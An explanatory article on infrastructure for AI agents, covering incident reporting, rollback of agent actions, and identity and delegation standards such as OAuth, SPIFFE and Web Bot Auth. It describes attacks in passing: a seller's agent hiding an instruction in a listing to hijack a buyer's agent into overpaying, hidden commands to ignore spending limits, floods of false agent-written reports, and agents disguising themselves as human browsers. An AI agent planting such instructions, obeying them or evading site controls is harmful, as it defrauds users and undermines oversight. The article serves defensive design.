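Incident reporting would need ways to collect information, file reports, filter out worthless ones and respond to the rest. Similar systems exist for traffic offences and cyberattacks, but Chan and colleagues add that agents themselves could file reports. If an agent sends a malicious prompt to another company's agent, the receiving agent can observe what happens next, but the sending agent's deployer can't. Such reports would be especially useful when people run agents on their own computers, because no deployer monitors those agents.

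Chan and colleagues wrote that existing reporting systems for AI took reports only from people, and that none committed a government or company to respond. Opening these systems to agents could make them much harder to run. For example, an attacker could have agents write thousands of plausible false reports to distract a regulator from a real incident. Linking each report to a verified person or company would make this harder, but it might also deter honest witnesses. Chan and colleagues suggested confidential reporting, as in aviation, to encourage companies to report their own failures. They also acknowledged that a report about an anonymous agent may contain too little information to investigate.

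As of September 2026, researchers were still working out what a report should contain. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes a preliminary scheme, based on the views of 23 experts, for reporting security incidents that involve agents. It argues that many incidents will be hard to reproduce unless reports cover the agent's autonomy, its memory, the tasks it delegated and its dealings with other agents. The experts also warned that reports could leak confidential information and that attackers could target the reporting process. A common form would help, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to act on the reports witnesses send.

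### Undoing what an agent did

Rollback infrastructure would let someone void or reverse an agent's action, and give users a way to request this. Banks already cancel fraudulent payments, and American law lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. Chan and colleagues want to make these remedies easier to use, prepare them for a possible surge in requests, and extend them to areas that have none.

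Some harm is impossible to undo. The 2025 paper gives the example of an agent that injures someone through a robot, for which compensation would be more appropriate than a rollback. The paper also lists the theft of sensitive data among the actions that rollbacks might address, but this is too optimistic, because deleting a stolen file doesn't erase what the thief has already learned from it.

Rollbacks also create moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the consequences of their mistakes. If users could easily reverse purchases, they might stop checking their agents, and developers might put less work into oversight layers. This would hurt merchants, who couldn't predict demand if customers' agents kept cancelling orders. Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollbacks as insurance, where users would pay premiums and a share of each loss. That would preserve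 some incentive to be careful, though it might leave poorer users without protection.

Several research systems can now reverse part of an agent's work. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes one that returns the agent and its working environment to an earlier point while preserving a memory of what went wrong. This is useful when an agent damages files on its own machine. But erasing a step from an agent's conversation does not recall a request already sent to another company, as *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. A system called Planarian tries to handle outside effects by recording an opposite action for each one, such as a refund for a payment, and carrying it out during a rollback. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this works only if an opposite action exists and succeeds.

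Restoring an agent to an earlier state can even cause new harm. Suppose an agent pays a bill, and its operator then restores it to a point before the payment. The agent now has no record of paying, so it tries again. Payment services often catch duplicates by recognising a repeated request, but a language model may produce a slightly different request the second time. This happened in the experiments in *ACRFence* (2026), and such checks missed the duplicates. *ACRFence* proposes logging irreversible actions and having a second model compare new requests with the log, but does not test an implementation of this defence.

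*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any form of rollback. Tools for detecting and repairing harm are generally less mature than those for identifying and connecting agents. MCP already links agents to services, and A2A links agents from different companies. But most monitoring tools work inside a single company's system, and common standards for recording what agents do are only starting to emerge. These gaps are a serious limitation when harm begins at one company and appears at another.

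### A trade that a third party can reverse

Chan and colleagues suggest that rollbacks could make people more willing to trade through agents. Two users could let their agents make a deal on the condition that it would be reversed if an independent third party, perhaps an automatic monitor, found that one agent had hijacked the other.

Suppose Omar's agent is selling a domain name and Lena's agent wants to buy it for at most €300. Omar's agent includes a hidden instruction in its description of the domain, and Lena's agent offers €3,000. An escrow service holds the money for two days while a monitor examines the agents' messages. The monitor finds the instruction, so the escrow service returns Lena's money and Omar keeps the domain.

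Even this simple reversal depends on the attribution tools. The monitor needs agent IDs to identify the two instances that made the deal and confirm that the messages came from them. It then needs a way to certify its finding, so that the escrow service can verify that the finding came from a monitor both sides accepted. The escrow service doesn't need Omar's legal name as long as it still holds the money. If Omar had already withdrawn the €3,000, however, Lena would need identity binding to find a person or company she could recover it from, and someone would need to have preserved the messages.

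The monitor's decision could be harder than the transfer. A hidden command to ignore a spending limit is clearly an attack, but a false claim that another buyer has offered €2,900 looks more like ordinary dishonest bargaining. Lena might also regret a fair purchase and plant an instruction in her own agent's records to make the agent look hijacked. If she had already resold the domain, reversing her purchase would mean taking it from a buyer who had done nothing wrong.

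## Whether existing certificates and login protocols are enough

To undo a trade like Omar and Lena's, someone has to find out which agents made it and who was behind them. Companies and websites already have ways to prove identity and grant access, but people who work on agents disagree about how well those methods will work for agents. Some want to adapt current standards. Chan and colleagues would reuse the standards and build what is missing, while others think agents need an identity system designed from scratch.

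### Adapting current standards

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose using commercial products to demonstrate how a company could manage its agents by adapting standards it may already have. These include OAuth, which gives limited access to accounts, and OpenID Connect, which extends OAuth with a signed token that identifies the person who logged in. Another candidate, SPIFFE, is a standard for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs instead of people.

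With these tools, an agent that manages an employee's calendar could have an identity separate from the employee's and permission to read only certain files. The company could then check its logs to see what the agent did and for whom.

The plan leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. Booth and colleagues start inside companies, which have more control over their agents and the systems those agents use, and they say later stages could cover public-facing agents. That is a sensible place to start, but it doesn't cover cases such as a small hotel receiving a booking from an unfamiliar agent. Even for use inside a company, the paper leaves some hard questions unanswered, such as how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

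NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's (2026) *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the summary of a conference talk scheduled for 10 November. Galluzzo writes that the feedback had shaped the project but still describes it as "planned", nine months after the concept paper appeared.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend the same standards to cover dealings with outside services. Suppose Maya, the café owner from the earlier example, wants her agent to buy paper cups. She logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, and registers the agent there, a step that software could complete automatically. The agent then carries three tokens:

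- The ID token, which the provider signs, says who Maya is.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token, which Maya signs, authorises the agent to act for her. It can include a spending limit and an expiry date.

The delegation token refers to the other two, for example by including a digital fingerprint of each, so a thief couldn't simply attach Maya's permission to a different agent. The shop checks the tokens before accepting the order.

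Maya could state her limits in plain English. A language model would turn them into precise rules for her to approve, and ordinary software would enforce the rules. South and colleagues consider plain English too ambiguous to rely on alone. Precise rules would still limit the damage if the agent followed a hidden instruction. However, an attacker might also manipulate the model that writes the rules, and Maya might approve a mistake.

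South and colleagues acknowledge that, under this design, users might have to authorise the agent separately at each service, and the identity provider could track the agent from one service to the next. An alternative is verifiable credentials, signed statements that an agent can present without going through a central provider each time. These protect privacy better, but developers would have to do more work to support functions such as revocation on a large scale.

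Alan Chan also co-authored that paper, and "Infrastructure for AI Agents" takes a similar view. Chan and colleagues suggest that identity binding could build on national digital wallets or on single sign-on, which lets people use a Google account, for example, to log in to other companies' websites. Besides the OAuth token limits already described, they point out that two agents have no comparable way to check each other. The agent-ID and delegation tokens are extensions that could fill some of these gaps.

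### The case for new foundations

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung argue in *AI Identity* (2026) that extending human identity systems to agents will fail. A person has one body, a continuous life and legal standing. But anyone with an agent's files can run hundreds of copies at once, a new prompt can change how each copy behaves, and the law doesn't treat any of them as a person. After reviewing about 80 sources, they conclude that agent identity must be designed "from first principles".

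Otsuka and colleagues show that current standards have serious gaps, but not that filling them requires starting again. In their own survey of the technology, they rate SPIFFE as ready for use and report that Block, a payments company, runs it together with OAuth in production. SPIFFE already handles large numbers of short-lived programs. Before issuing an identity, its software can check which account a program runs under and which software image it came from.

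*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype of a more radical system. It criticises South and colleagues for depending on central identity providers, whose failure or compromise would affect everyone who relies on them. It also objects to using keys as proof of identity, because someone who steals an agent's key can run different code and still produce valid signatures.

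Their system ties each agent to a human who is liable for it. The agent's software checks the user's biometric data, such as a fingerprint, before it will work. A blockchain, a public record that no single company controls, links the agent to a verified person without revealing their private details. The agent also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without exposing confidential data, that it ran the registered program.

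These proofs are slow to produce. On an Apple M1 computer, the prototype took 15 seconds to prove the biometric check, 31 seconds to prove the agent's configuration and about 38 to 40 seconds for each of three task steps, more than two and a half minutes in total. Checking each proof took less than a tenth of a second, so nearly all the delay would be on the side of Maya's agent rather than the shop. The test programs ran for less than 20 milliseconds each, so the results are little guide to how long it would take to prove what a large language model computed. Even this system relies on an existing standard, verifiable credentials, to show what the user has permitted.

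### Passing authority through several agents

Suppose Maya's agent asks a purchasing agent to find the cups, and the purchasing agent asks a third agent to pay for them. The shop needs to know whether Maya's permission extends to the third agent, and what limits she set on it.

Extensions to OAuth can put both the user and the agent in one token, which covers the first step. But Otsuka and colleagues say that no deployed protocol can prove, at the third or fourth step, which person authorised which agent to take which action. They favour letting each agent pass on only part of the authority it received. Services can't yet enforce this reliably, because no widely used token records the whole chain and they have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. If Maya allows "café supplies up to €500" and her agent passes on "kitchen goods up to €400", software can easily compare the amounts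 but not the categories.

South and colleagues suggest having the receiving agent restate its permission in precise terms. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it takes this to mean read-only access to two columns of a particular dataset. The user or the first agent approves this reading, and the system records it. This avoids needing a universal vocabulary, but the user or an agent has to approve a new translation at each step. South and colleagues don't assess how reliably language models can translate permissions, leaving that to later work.

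A draft proposal called AIMS covers longer chains, but its security section was only a placeholder when Otsuka and colleagues examined it. They recommend research into schemes in which each agent signs a record of who gave it authority and whom it gave authority to. Existing digital signatures could do much of this. Getting companies to agree on a format and vocabulary is harder, which fits Chan and colleagues' view that existing standards need additions more than replacement.

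### Identity and behaviour

A valid credential is little evidence of what an agent will do next. If Maya's agent follows an attacker's instruction hidden on a web page, its tokens remain valid. Lin and colleagues' proof could show that the agent is still running its registered program, but that program can follow the hidden instruction. Otsuka and colleagues make a similar point about secure hardware, which will run a hijacked agent just as it would any other. They question whether cryptography could ever prove an agent's intent.

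New foundations therefore have no clear advantage on this point. Limits on what an agent can do are more useful, because they work even when it behaves badly. A credential can also help by describing what an agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that can read text but not watch video. It logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials, misses a specialist's recorded assessment and recommends a diagnosis anyway. If the agent's credential had stated this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. But someone would still have to certify that the description was accurate.

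### Recognising strangers on the open web

A single authority can issue identities that every system inside one company accepts, but a service at another company may have no reason to trust whoever issued an agent's credentials. South and colleagues' tokens help only if the shop trusts Maya's identity provider. A public blockchain makes a registration easy to find, but the shop still has to trust whoever verified the person behind it.

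Web Bot Auth is a simpler scheme for websites and bots that have no existing relationship. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, who work for Cloudflare and Google, describe how it works:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one, usually at a standard address on its own website.
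2. When the agent requests a page, it signs part of the request with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is visiting and the address of the operator's keys, and has an expiry time.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature.
4. The site decides whether to allow, slow down or block the request.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. The site can recognise the same address next time, even if the operator has changed its keys. If the address is on a well-known company's domain, this may be all the site needs. But, as with a website's certificate, the signature alone doesn't show who is behind an unfamiliar domain. It also doesn't show which instance of the agent sent the request, which user the agent is working for or whether the request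 is safe.

| What a shop might want to know | Web Bot Auth | South and colleagues' tokens | Binding Agent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the agent? | Whoever controls a web address | The user, through an identity provider | The user, through a public blockchain |
| Is there a verified person behind it? | Not shown | Depends on the provider's checks | Yes, though the name can stay private |
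| What may it do? | Not shown | Limits in the delegation token | Limits in a separate credential |
| Is it running the registered program? | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |
| Will it behave well? | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Some of these omissions are deliberate. Meunier and Major warn that a key for each user would make people easy to track. They also leave delegation to other specifications. If an agent uses a remote browser, both can sign the request, but the signatures show that the browser forwarded the agent's request, not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

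The scheme also has security weaknesses. If an agent signs only the site's name, anyone who captures the signature can use it for other requests to that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and encourage agents to sign more of each request. If a key is stolen, the operator can remove it from its website, but other sites may keep accepting it until they refresh their copies. An operator with a bad reputation can also move to a new address, so the scheme mainly serves honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

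The IETF approved a working group in October 2025. Its charter, *Web Bot Auth* (2025), covers bots in general, including those run by search engines. The earlier proposal for the group left most "agentic" uses out of scope because they were more uncertain and complex. The group was due to submit its authentication method for final review by 30 April 2026, but the 1 September version was still a working-group draft. That draft expires in March 2027 unless replaced.

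### How many agents identify themselves

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information about 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They began with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that people could use without programming skills and that either had attracted wide interest or came from major developers. They recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent but did not test its behaviour. They invited the developers to correct the entries, but only four gave substantive comments.

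Few of the agents were easy for websites to recognise. Only 7 of the 30 published both their IP addresses and a stable User-Agent string (the name a program gives when it contacts a website). Another 6 explicitly used names like Chrome's and IP addresses like those of ordinary users. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the agents disclosed by default that they were AI, though some may have done so without documenting it.

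The Model Context Protocol had spread further, with 20 of the agents supporting it. Only 6 supported Agent2Agent, all of them business products. These figures are a year old, and support for Agent2Agent may well have grown since.

Operators also have reasons to avoid identification, since a site can more easily block an agent it recognises. Staufer and colleagues report that Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user is like a human assistant, and so needn't follow the instructions that websites publish for bots. Voluntary signatures will do little to change this unless websites offer signed agents better access.

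### Adoption, lock-in and exclusion

Chan and colleagues consider adoption a problem for all agent infrastructure, but more so for some parts than others. A company can benefit from an oversight layer or a rollback tool even if nobody else has one, whereas an agent ID is useful only if others recognise it. This favours large companies that can bring partners with them, as Google did when it launched Agent2Agent, and a smaller company might fail even with a better system.

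A dominant company could also keep its system incompatible with those of its rivals. Chan and colleagues compare this to online reviews, where a restaurant can't move its profile from Yelp to Google. If an agent's reputation worked the same way, switching to another provider would mean starting with no record. The EU's Digital Markets Act has encouraged messaging services to work together, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether similar rules could apply to agent infrastructure.

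Widespread adoption creates a different risk, because a flawed standard can become hard to replace. Chan and colleagues' example is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to share which internet addresses they can reach. The protocol doesn't verify this information. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country, but accidentally sent its false routing information abroad and brought YouTube down worldwide. A verifiable version has spread slowly. A network that leaves a common protocol can lose traffic, and may see little benefit until enough others have moved too.

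Web Bot Auth already has a much milder version of this problem. Early drafts used a simpler format for the address of an operator's keys, and some deployments still send it, so Meunier and Major allow sites to accept both. Changing the format would be harder if thousands of companies depended on it, which is a good reason to decide how keys will be revoked, and how authority will pass between agents, before the scheme is widely used.

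Identity requirements could also shut out honest people. Otsuka and colleagues point out that large companies have staff to manage credentials, while hobbyists and open-source projects often don't. Services that blocked every agent without the right credentials would select for resources more than trustworthiness. Employees whose useful agents were blocked might also run them through unapproved channels, where nobody monitors them.

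Web Bot Auth partly addresses this concern. An operator can publish a key without a central registry's permission, and Meunier and Major say that a missing signature is not evidence of bad intent. But they let each site decide which agents to accept, so popular sites could still admit only those from famous companies. Intermediaries such as Cloudflare can also check signatures for many websites, which would give their default settings a lot of influence over which agents can use the web.

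Otsuka and colleagues suggest researching systems that require strong credentials only for high-risk actions. Under such a system, an agent could look up the price of paper cups without identifying itself, but would need to show who was responsible before ordering 40,000 of them on credit.
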